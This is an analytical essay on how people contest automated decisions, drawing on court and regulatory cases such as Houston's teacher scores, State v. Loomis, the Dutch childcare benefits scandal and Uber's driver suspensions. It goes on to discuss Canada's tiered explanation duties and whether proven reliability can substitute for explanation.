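In a real dispute, unlike an experiment with planted mistakes, nobody knows at the start whether there was a mistake, and the organisation that made the decision usually holds most of the evidence. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* to find out how organisations respond to challenges and when the challengers succeed. In Bovens's terms, they treat the challengers as a forum and the organisation as the actor that has to answer.

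### How the researchers chose the 43 cases

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They added cases from two earlier academic studies and from the news, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, so manifestos and general online complaints didn't count. They stopped when further cases added nothing new.

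This method can show what kinds of things happen in disputes, but not how often. If a bank blamed a customer for a missed payment by someone with the same name, then corrected the error after one phone call, the case would never appear in the study because nobody would write about it. Some of the cases, such as residents' opposition to data centres and Google employees' protests against military contracts, also have little to do with decisions about individuals.

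Affected individuals mostly complained or sued after they had lost something. Public-interest groups took up harms spread across many people, while unions and professional bodies sometimes acted before any harm occurred. Pi and colleagues also count regulators as challengers when those regulators lack the power to enforce their decisions. European authorities, for example, have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

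People who began by objecting to one output often went on to question the system's design, how the organisation supervised it, or whether anyone should use AI for that purpose.

### Six ways organisations responded

Organisations mostly resisted. Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six kinds. Three of the examples below, two from Arkansas and one from Idaho, concern Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

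| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions |
| Denying or playing down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some Medicaid patients had gained hours of home care under a new algorithm, though nearly half had lost a substantial number |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
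| Justifying the algorithm | The UK's prime minister called the algorithm used for A-level exam grades in 2020 "robust" and "dependable" |
| Keeping the workings secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm |

Courts rejected the arguments from Workday and Clearview. But defeating such arguments can take challengers months of work, since they have to prove that somebody is responsible, or that the harm is real, before anyone discusses a remedy.

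One way to explain an algorithm is to justify its use. Arkansas officials defended theirs as "much more objective" than human assessors, who might show favouritism. Even if that was true in general, it did not explain why a disabled person's carer now came for fewer hours. Arkansas eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and public protest.

### What distinguished the cases that ended in change

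Pi and colleagues identify five factors that helped challengers:

- a tangible harm that they could trace to a particular organisation
- allies and publicity
- an affordable alternative to the system
- a body able to enforce a result
- a way of framing the complaint that suited the result they wanted

Strong evidence and public support did not make up for the lack of an authority with power over the company. Authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over copyright and Europeans who complained about Clearview all had well-documented grievances and active supporters. The authors obtained a settlement in a US court that had power over Anthropic, but the European authorities had no such power over Clearview.

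Organisations gave way within a year in four cases: the A-level algorithm, Stanford University's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, and two chatbots that gave harmful responses. In each, the harm was immediate, its source was obvious, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The UK government, for instance, could use teachers' assessments instead of the algorithm's grades.

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, took much longer. The state claimed that the formula used to cut disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret, which kept them from examining it. Their lawyers argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful opportunity to challenge the cuts. The argument succeeded, and in 2017 the state came under a court-backed obligation to replace the system. It had still not fully done so by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

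The five factors do not include explanation, though people need some information to trace a harm to its source. The researchers derived the factors from the same cases they use to illustrate them, so the list is better treated as hypotheses than as a tested account of what works. The disputes below show in more detail what people were told and whether it helped.

### Houston's teachers and scores they could not check

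Starting in 2011, Houston's school district evaluated many of its teachers partly by scores from EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. Teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but SAS, the software company that owned the model, kept its equations and code secret. The teachers' union and several of its members sued the district.

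In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected most of the plaintiffs' claims, holding that the district could rationally use the scores even if they were imprecise. But he allowed one claim to go to trial, that the district was putting teachers' jobs at risk without giving them a fair chance to show that a score was wrong. The district conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong. To correct one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores too.

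The judge thought SAS could keep its secrets, but that if a public body makes important employment decisions with a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the remedy is to end that policy. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

The teachers therefore won without learning how the model had produced their scores, and the court never established whether any particular score was wrong. They succeeded because nobody could give them an explanation they could check. Pi and colleagues conclude that challengers should argue about fair procedure as well as accuracy, because an organisation can more easily dispute accuracy on its own terms. The teachers still needed an expert witness, a court with authority over the district and a union able to sustain a lawsuit.

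### A secret risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge read a report in which COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him as high risk. The tool's developer would not reveal how it weighted his answers and criminal record, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy. He lost, even though he had a lawyer and the court had full power over his case.

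The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had received the report and could check the information behind it, which came from his own answers and public records. It also accepted that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score.

The court ruled that in future cases a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also warn judges about the tool's limits, including that its weights are secret and that studies suggest it might disproportionately rate members of minority groups as high risk. Judges can learn from these warnings why they should be cautious about scores in general, but not whether a particular score is wrong.

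The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check his data, whereas the Houston judge worried that the calculation could be wrong. Under the Wisconsin standard, the refused loan applicant could show that one of the missed payments belonged to someone else, but could not find out if a programming error had deducted 40 points instead of 20 for two missed payments. The comparison is imperfect because the Houston scores could lead to teachers losing their jobs, while the Wisconsin court believed that the COMPAS score had made no difference to the sentence.

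### Dutch families flagged without knowing why

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. It used a model to select benefit applications for checks. Pi and colleagues note that the system treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors.

Parents did not know that the model had flagged them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-risk applications did not know the reasons for the scores. Officials often wrote to parents that their evidence was insufficient without saying what was missing. Some parents later asked for their files and received largely blacked-out pages.

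The model was only part of the problem. The authority also targeted parents because of the childcare agency they used, without needing a risk score. Officials then demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Before then, a parent who knew exactly why the authority had flagged them could still have lost an appeal.

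A parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament uncovered the facts. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority for unlawfully using nationality data. The full explanation, which followed public pressure, helped establish who deserved compensation, but it came too late to spare many families years of debt.

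### Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the data protection authority CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority investigated in cooperation with CNIL, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026.

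The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low. No human took part in these decisions, which cut off the drivers' income from Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, according to a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

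Uber disputes some of the findings. In a statement reported in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

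Explanations had already been an issue earlier in the same case. In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected that Uber offered drivers its guidance notes only in English. The authority fined Uber €10 million in that decision, and Uber is also contesting this fine.

For its main finding in 2026, the authority had to establish whether a person had considered a driver's case before the driver lost access. It didn't have to work out why the software flagged any particular driver, and even an accurate explanation of that would not have shown whether a person had considered the case.

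The drivers still have no remedy, because an administrative fine does not compensate them. Sterling reports that the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers seek data about decisions affecting their work, is preparing a class action for compensation. The fine may also be overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, nearly 40% of the value of all fines announced under the GDPR.

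### A refused loan and two organisations

The Italian case began when a woman who worked for Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied for one of its BancoPosta loans through a staff portal. Poste handles the applications, but Deutsche Bank assesses applicants' creditworthiness and decides whether to lend. The bank refused her the loan.

According to her complaint, the bank then entered her net income and existing debts in a platform that Poste's loan staff could read. Anyone using the workstation of one post office's director could read it too. In its privacy notice, the bank had promised to send Poste "exclusively the outcome of the check" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*).

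Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) reports that, according to the bank, applicants receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. The bank can use a free-text field to tell Poste why it refused, so that Poste can explain the refusal to the applicant. In this case, the field contained information from a credit database, so her colleagues could see details behind the refusal that the bank's process did not show her directly.

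In January 2024 she complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, about the bank alone. According to Rijo, the authority's staff realised that the investigation should probably cover Poste too and asked whether she wanted to extend her complaint, which she did. Without that suggestion, she might have pursued only one of the two organisations that held her data.

In decisions issued on 7 October 2026, the Garante found that Poste and Deutsche Bank each used applicants' data for its own purposes, although their contracts described each as merely processing data for the other. Each should therefore have told applicants that the other received their data. imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026) gives the fines as €48,000 for Poste and €33,000 for the bank, and the bank also has six months to correct its privacy notice. Poste had argued that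 a short notice spares people "privacy fatigue", but the Garante held that brevity does not excuse leaving out essential information.

Contestability points out that in these rulings the Garante did not find that any decision was automated, and did not consider whether the applicant had received adequate reasons. She did not get the loan, but Poste updated its notice, the bank told its staff to put less personal data in messages about loans, and both companies erased her data.

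She had asked for that erasure, and it protected her privacy at work. But an applicant who wants to contest the refusal itself should think carefully before asking for the same, because the records may be the only evidence of why the bank refused.

According to Moldova's data protection authority, the NCPDP, a German customer complained about a bank's automated refusal to give him a credit card. He doubted the decision because he had a good credit score and a high regular income. The German regulator found that the bank had violated the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and access to information, and fined it. The customer needed the regulator to enforce his right to the reasons for the refusal.

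### How much the explanations mattered

No organisation in these disputes explained its decision and then corrected it because of what the explanation revealed. Cases reach courts and regulators when the parties can't settle them earlier, so these disputes mostly exclude successful explanations and don't prove that explanations are useless.

The disputes suggest that information is more useful when it reaches someone with the skill and authority to act on it. A single Uber driver could hardly have established that no employee reviewed suspensions across Europe, because that required evidence of the company's general practice. The Dutch regulator could demand such evidence, but it acted on a joint complaint from more than 170 drivers, who had help from a human rights organisation. Houston's teachers similarly relied on their union and an expert to show that nobody outside SAS could reproduce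 a score.

Much of the decisive information was also about procedure: whether people could check a score, whether a human took part, and which organisation held the data. An organisation can record all of this even if its model is too complex for anyone to explain. Such records helped expose faulty practices but did not automatically produce a remedy for each person. The Uber drivers may need a second lawsuit to get any money, and Idaho's plaintiffs needed continued pressure for years after their legal victory.

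Explanations could have helped most at the beginning, when decisions were still easy to correct. A Dutch parent who learned from the first letter that a signature was missing might have supplied it within days. That would not have helped parents whom the tax authority was determined to treat as fraudsters, but it could have kept some honest mistakes from turning into years of debt.

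## How much explanation accountability needs

A Dutch parent whose application lacked a signature needed one sentence from the tax authority, whereas Houston's teachers needed somebody outside SAS to be able to reproduce their scores. A decision-maker can explain a decision at six levels. For the refused loan, they would look like this:

| Level | What the bank would provide |
|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that it uses automated scoring to decide on loans |
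| Description of the system | The four features the scorecard uses, where the data come from and how the bank uses the pass mark |
| Main reasons | A statement that missed payments were the main reason for this refusal |
| What would have changed the result | A statement that €350 more in monthly income would have been enough |
| Checkable record | The four values on file and their sources, the score of 53, the version of the scorecard and what any employee did |
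| Expert access | Permission for an auditor or court expert to run the scorecard and examine how the bank built and tested it |

The levels are ordered roughly by how much the bank has to reveal, from least to most, but a bank can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones. For example, an expert could test the scorecard for months without the applicant learning anything.

### What each level lets people do

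An applicant learns from a notice that there is a system to ask about and that rights concerning automated decisions may apply. The Dutch parents did not know that a model had flagged them, so they could not ask about it. But the bank gives approved and refused applicants the same notice, so it contains no information about a particular decision.

A description of the system lets people criticise the rule. The applicant could object to losing points for a recent move, a regulator could ask for evidence that recent movers default more often, and a court could decide whether the bank can legally use each feature. But none of them could tell from the description that the bank had the wrong number of missed payments for this applicant.

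Canada's public register of government AI systems shows how little a description can contain. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, 86% of which concerned systems for internal use. The entries concentrated on technical capabilities and mostly left out the staff's discretion, training and ways of dealing with uncertainty. The researchers call the result "visibility without contestability". The government published the register in November 2025 as an early version to gather feedback, so later versions may contain more.

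An applicant who receives the main reasons knows which part of their credit file to check. A reviewer can see whether the score depends on something doubtful, and a regulator can compare the reasons that different groups receive. But the reasons may not include the recorded value of a factor or the bank's justification for counting that factor at all.

Telling applicants what would have changed the result helps them plan. It also shows a reviewer how close the case was, since an applicant who is seven points short deserves a second look more than one who is forty short. The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that a statement of what would have changed the result could be an adequate explanation in a case like CK's. As the loan example showed, though, a true statement about income doesn't reveal that a missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone with the same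 name.

With a checkable record, the applicant can see that the bank counted two missed payments and that one was on somebody else's account. A reviewer can correct the entry and recalculate the score as 63. A regulator or court can reconstruct the decision without relying on the bank's explanation. In *Evolving AI based automation*, a paper about public authorities in the EU, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that detailed reasoning, especially about the information and data used, is a precondition for any kind of human review. They add that it would help make legal remedies effective and allow regular monitoring. The record should contain only what the bank used, because people in the FCA's experiment found wrong entries harder to spot when they had more to read.

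Expert access can reveal faults that no individual could find, such as a programming error that deducts 40 points instead of 20 for two missed payments, or a feature that stands in for race. Regulators increasingly want this kind of evidence. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A bank can give an expert access without publishing trade secrets. But the expert would have no reason to suspect that one of the missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name. Only the applicant knows that, so expert access can't replace the record.

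### Which levels each type of model can support

| Level | Scorecard, small tree or additive model | Boosted trees or neural network | Language model that recommends the decision | Language model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the system | Complete, including the rule | Purpose, data and tested performance, but no readable rule | The same, as far as the supplier discloses it | The same, plus the tools the agent can use |
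| Main reasons | Exact, once the bank chooses a comparison group | Estimates, on which methods can disagree | The model's own account, which can omit a cause | The same, and the cause may lie in an earlier step |
| What would have changed the result | Exact | Exact for any change the bank tests | An estimate from repeated runs | An uncertain estimate, because the agent may take different steps |
| Checkable record | Data and the whole calculation | Data and output, without a calculation people can follow | Data, instructions and full text of the response | Every document and action, if the bank logs them |
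| Expert access | Full inspection | Full testing, limited understanding | Often testing only, if the bank rents the model | Testing, plus inspection of the log |

Complex models lag furthest behind simpler ones in providing the main reasons for a decision. A bank that uses a neural network can be excused for not knowing exactly how much each factor mattered, but not for failing to show an applicant the two missed payments on their record.

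The table covers only the system's part in a decision. If an employee refuses a loan because of a note on the file, the bank can give the real reason no matter how complex its model is.

### How Canada assigns impact levels

Canada's federal government has tried to match safeguards to what is at stake. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers administrative decisions, such as those on permits, benefits and entry to Canada, even if an official makes the final decision.

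The directive also covers any technology that replaces or assists human judgement, including regression and simple rules. It would apply to a federal department that used the invented scorecard to allocate loans, whether or not the scorecard counts as AI. The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

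Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points in total, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project, including whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 22 |
| System | 17 |
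| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible | 52 |
| Data | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may take 15% off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: I (up to 25%), II (26% to 50%), III (51% to 75%) or IV (76% and above).

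A system with a risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, is at Level III. If the department responsible for it earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

This arithmetic has some odd consequences. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system with such severe effects would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 35 of them to reach Level III. The "data" area can also contribute more points than the "impact" area.

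Departments that don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated how its system affects disabled people could therefore get a lower impact level than one that investigated and found a problem. Scoring unknown answers as high risk would give departments a reason to find out.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticized the questionnaire for relying on subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, and for giving departments no room to elaborate. Its example was a completed assessment of a tool that read employee reviews. The 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more space for explaining effects and precautions.

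### What each impact level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains a draft of the 2025 amendments that sets duties for each impact level. The final wording may differ, but the government's 2026 guidance on the questionnaire also describes peer review and human involvement that increase with the impact level.

| Duty in the draft | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
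|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in plain language | Yes | Yes | Yes, with directions to the published explanation | Yes, with directions to the published explanation |
| Published explanation of the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual explanation of a refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
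| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The published explanation has to cover the system's role, its data and their sources, the criteria it applies, any audit results and the main factors behind decisions. Most organisations publish much less than this. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* did not even require notice at Level I.

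At Level II and above, anyone refused a benefit or service must also receive the reason for the decision. The department must describe the main factors that led to the output, for example by giving their weights, and state how officials used it. If the invented scorecard belonged to a federal department, the refused applicant could learn that each missed payment lowered the score by 10 points and whether an official had reconsidered the case.

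The draft does not clearly require the department to list the values it recorded or to say what would have changed the result. An applicant whose record includes a namesake's missed payment might get an excellent explanation of the scorecard but never see the one wrong number. The department has to document its decisions and keep its data traceable, so it should have that number and could easily send it with the refusal.

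The individual explanation Canada requires is also the same from Level II to Level IV. Above Level II, Canada mainly requires more human involvement, through a human decision-maker, more reviewers and more senior approval. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. An official who makes the final decision needs good information as much as the applicant does.

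A flat requirement is defensible, because longer explanations don't necessarily help people judge a decision. But a decision with irreversible effects calls for a different kind of explanation than a decision the person can appeal next week. At Level IV, the department could show people the data it has recorded about them before it decides.

The directive has stronger requirements for expert access. A department that uses a company's software must keep the right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts do so. Houston's school district had no comparable way to check its teachers' scores.

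### A readable model and unreadable refusals

Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications shows what this scheme can miss. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's impact assessment, which put the system at Level II, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically confirms some applicants' eligibility. Only officers can refuse a visa, and they do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis.

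The immigration department's model is a decision tree. Outside reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

Applicants saw none of this. One person wrote that a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover was refused on the grounds that his assets and finances were insufficient for the trip. Others compared bank balances, nationalities and family ties to guess what officers wanted. Some described how waiting affected them, among them a pregnant woman who had hoped her parents could come to help and someone with a time-limited job offer. The government's assessment had rated the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms.

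People who post about visas online are not typical of all applicants, and only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts were in groups about visitor visas. The researchers collected the posts in September 2025, before older systems had to meet the amended directive, so the posts aren't evidence of how the new duties work. The posts also can't show that the system caused any particular refusal, since officers make all refusals.

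The case still shows that a department can explain its decisions badly even when it explains its model well. A reviewer could follow every branch of the tree, but the man with the stopover needed to know how much money the officer thought he should have, and an accurate explanation of the tree would not have included that figure.

### What should raise the required level

Canada's approach follows a long tradition in administrative law. As the 2023 directive explains, the more significant a decision and its effects on someone's rights and interests, the more procedural fairness that person is due. This seems right as a starting point, but there are reasons other than severity to explain a decision more fully.

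How easily a decision can be reversed affects when people need an explanation. If a bank can reverse a refusal within a week, a letter that explains it well afterwards may be enough. But if a family would lose its home in the meantime, the bank should let them check the facts before it decides.

The likelihood of error matters because an explanation can only correct mistakes that exist. A rough estimate of the benefit of a checkable record is:

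benefit per refusal = chance that the refusal is wrong × extra share of wrong refusals the record would expose × harm avoided by correcting one

Here are two invented cases:

| | Chance that the refusal is wrong | Extra share exposed | Harm avoided | Benefit per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loan, based on an error-prone credit file | 5% | 40% | €500 | €10 |
| Large loan, based on documents the applicant has already checked | 0.5% | 10% | €10,000 | €5 |

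The large loan matters twenty times as much to its applicant, but the record helps the small-loan applicant more, so a scale based only on impact would give the record to the wrong applicant first. This calculation can't settle what a bank owes people, because it leaves out respect and because the error rate is hard to know when few people learn why they were refused. But the calculation is a good reason to ask how error-prone the data are, which Canada's questionnaire partly covers.

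How much people depend on the decision-maker should also count, because the harder it is for them to go elsewhere, the more they need a way to get a wrong decision corrected. Someone who wants to visit Canada has only one government to ask. A borrower can try another bank, but this helps little if every bank uses the same credit bureau's score.

The explanation needed also depends on how many people a system affects. Losing a €10 phone contract is a minor setback, but a flaw in the scoring could affect millions of people, few of whom would bother to complain. Expert access would solve this problem where longer letters would not, because one investigation can find a fault that affects everybody. Canada's guidance recommends reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles many cases, but the directive sets the number of outside experts by impact level.

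A single scale for how much explanation to give is too crude. What explanation a person receives, and when, should depend on how severe and reversible the decision is and how much they depend on the decision-maker. If the data is prone to errors, the decision-maker should also provide a record that can be checked, even when the stakes are modest. The more people a system affects, the more closely experts should examine it.

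### Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

For accountability, some writers on medicine would rather have proof that a system works than more explanation of how it works. Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already accept treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks explaining how a result came about can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine.

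Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), but mainly because they doubt the explanations. A heat map, for instance, leaves the doctor to guess what in the highlighted area affected the model's output. They think current methods can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but can't justify its output for one patient. They recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

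The experiment with hospital clinicians supports them. A biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and heat maps recovered only about two of those points. A regulator that required such explanations would have added reassurance without preventing most of the harm.

It is harder to show that testing alone is enough. A model that is accurate on past records can still be dangerous in use. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They were at lower risk in the data because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that used the prediction to send them home could have killed some of them. More testing on the same records would have confirmed the pattern, but people noticed the problem because they could read the rule.

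Claims of reliability can also be wrong. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital. It missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. This supports Ghassemi and colleagues' demand for testing at other hospitals and shows that a developer's own figures aren't proof of reliability. Establishing reliability requires expert access, so it can't replace all six levels.

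The argument is even weaker for lending than for medicine. A hospital can often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank learns only whether the people it approved repay. If it lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 28 default, it can show that 96% of its approvals were sound. It has no such figure for the 300 it refused, who are the ones asking for an explanation. The bank could lend to a random sample of people just below the pass mark to see how many repay, but few banks would want to do this on a large scale.

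Interests also differ between medicine and lending. Doctors and patients usually want the same outcome, while a bank loses little by refusing a good borrower. Patients can also decline a treatment, but a loan applicant has no such choice about a refusal.

Proof that a drug works does not show that a nurse has the right patient, so hospitals check patients' wristbands however good the trial results were. The refused applicant has the same kind of problem, because the scorecard may be reliable while the file contains someone else's missed payment. A system can do well on substantive fairness and badly on procedural fairness, or the reverse. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* treats accuracy and reliability as matters of substantive fairness, and due process and the right to an explanation as matters of procedural fairness.

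London's argument shows that accountability does not require explaining the mechanism behind every output. If independent trials show that a model detects cancers doctors miss, and a biopsy will soon confirm or refute each finding, the hospital can reasonably use the model without knowing which patterns it relies on. The hospital would still have to tell patients that it uses the model, and give them evidence of how well it works and a record showing that the scan was theirs.

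### When an organisation cannot reach the required level

Suppose a bank has to state its main reasons for a refusal, but its model is too complex for it to identify them reliably. Case-by-case exceptions are better than a general exemption for complex models, because someone outside the project has to accept the justification. Under Canada's directive, for example, a department seeking an exception has to explain why it can't comply, get approval from two senior officials and apply to a government-wide review board.

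The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) requires an organisation to ensure that its system complies with the laws that apply to an equivalent decision made without automation. If a loan officer must give reasons, the same duty applies when software replaces the officer. The organisation chose the software, so it should bear the consequences when the software can't do part of the job.

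A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) about UK credit decisions similarly argues that rights and regulation should put the burden on lenders instead of borrowers and require lenders to use systems that are "explainable by design". The Houston judge took much the same view of teachers' scores when he allowed SAS to keep its secrets but suggested that the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers.

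A ban on opaque models is easiest to defend when there is a good alternative. If a scorecard predicts defaults nearly as well as the neural network, a bank gives up little by using it, as Rudin's argument for interpretable models suggests. If the network would let the bank approve many more good borrowers, a ban would hurt those borrowers, some of whom might have been better off getting a loan and never needing an explanation.

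The bank could then use the network only to approve people, as Canada's visa system does when it confirms eligibility. Everyone else would go to the scorecard, and the bank could explain each refusal with points. The refused applicant could get the missed payment corrected, score 63 and receive the loan.

That explanation would be useful but incomplete. The applicant would also have received the loan if the network had approved them, so the network's output was part of the cause. If the network approved fewer people from one neighbourhood, the scorecard's reasons would not show this. The bank would have to tell applicants about both stages, let experts test the network for such patterns, and check that people sent to the second stage don't wait much longer.

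Sometimes an opaque model has no acceptable alternative. A hospital's model might detect a fatal condition much better than its doctors can, and if the hospital turned it off to satisfy a rule about explanations, more patients would die. An exception makes sense there if independent trials have established the benefit, and if the hospital keeps records, monitors results and reviews the exception when a more readable model appears. A bank whose opaque model is merely more profitable has no comparable case for an exception, and it shouldn't use the model to refuse people if it can't tell them why.
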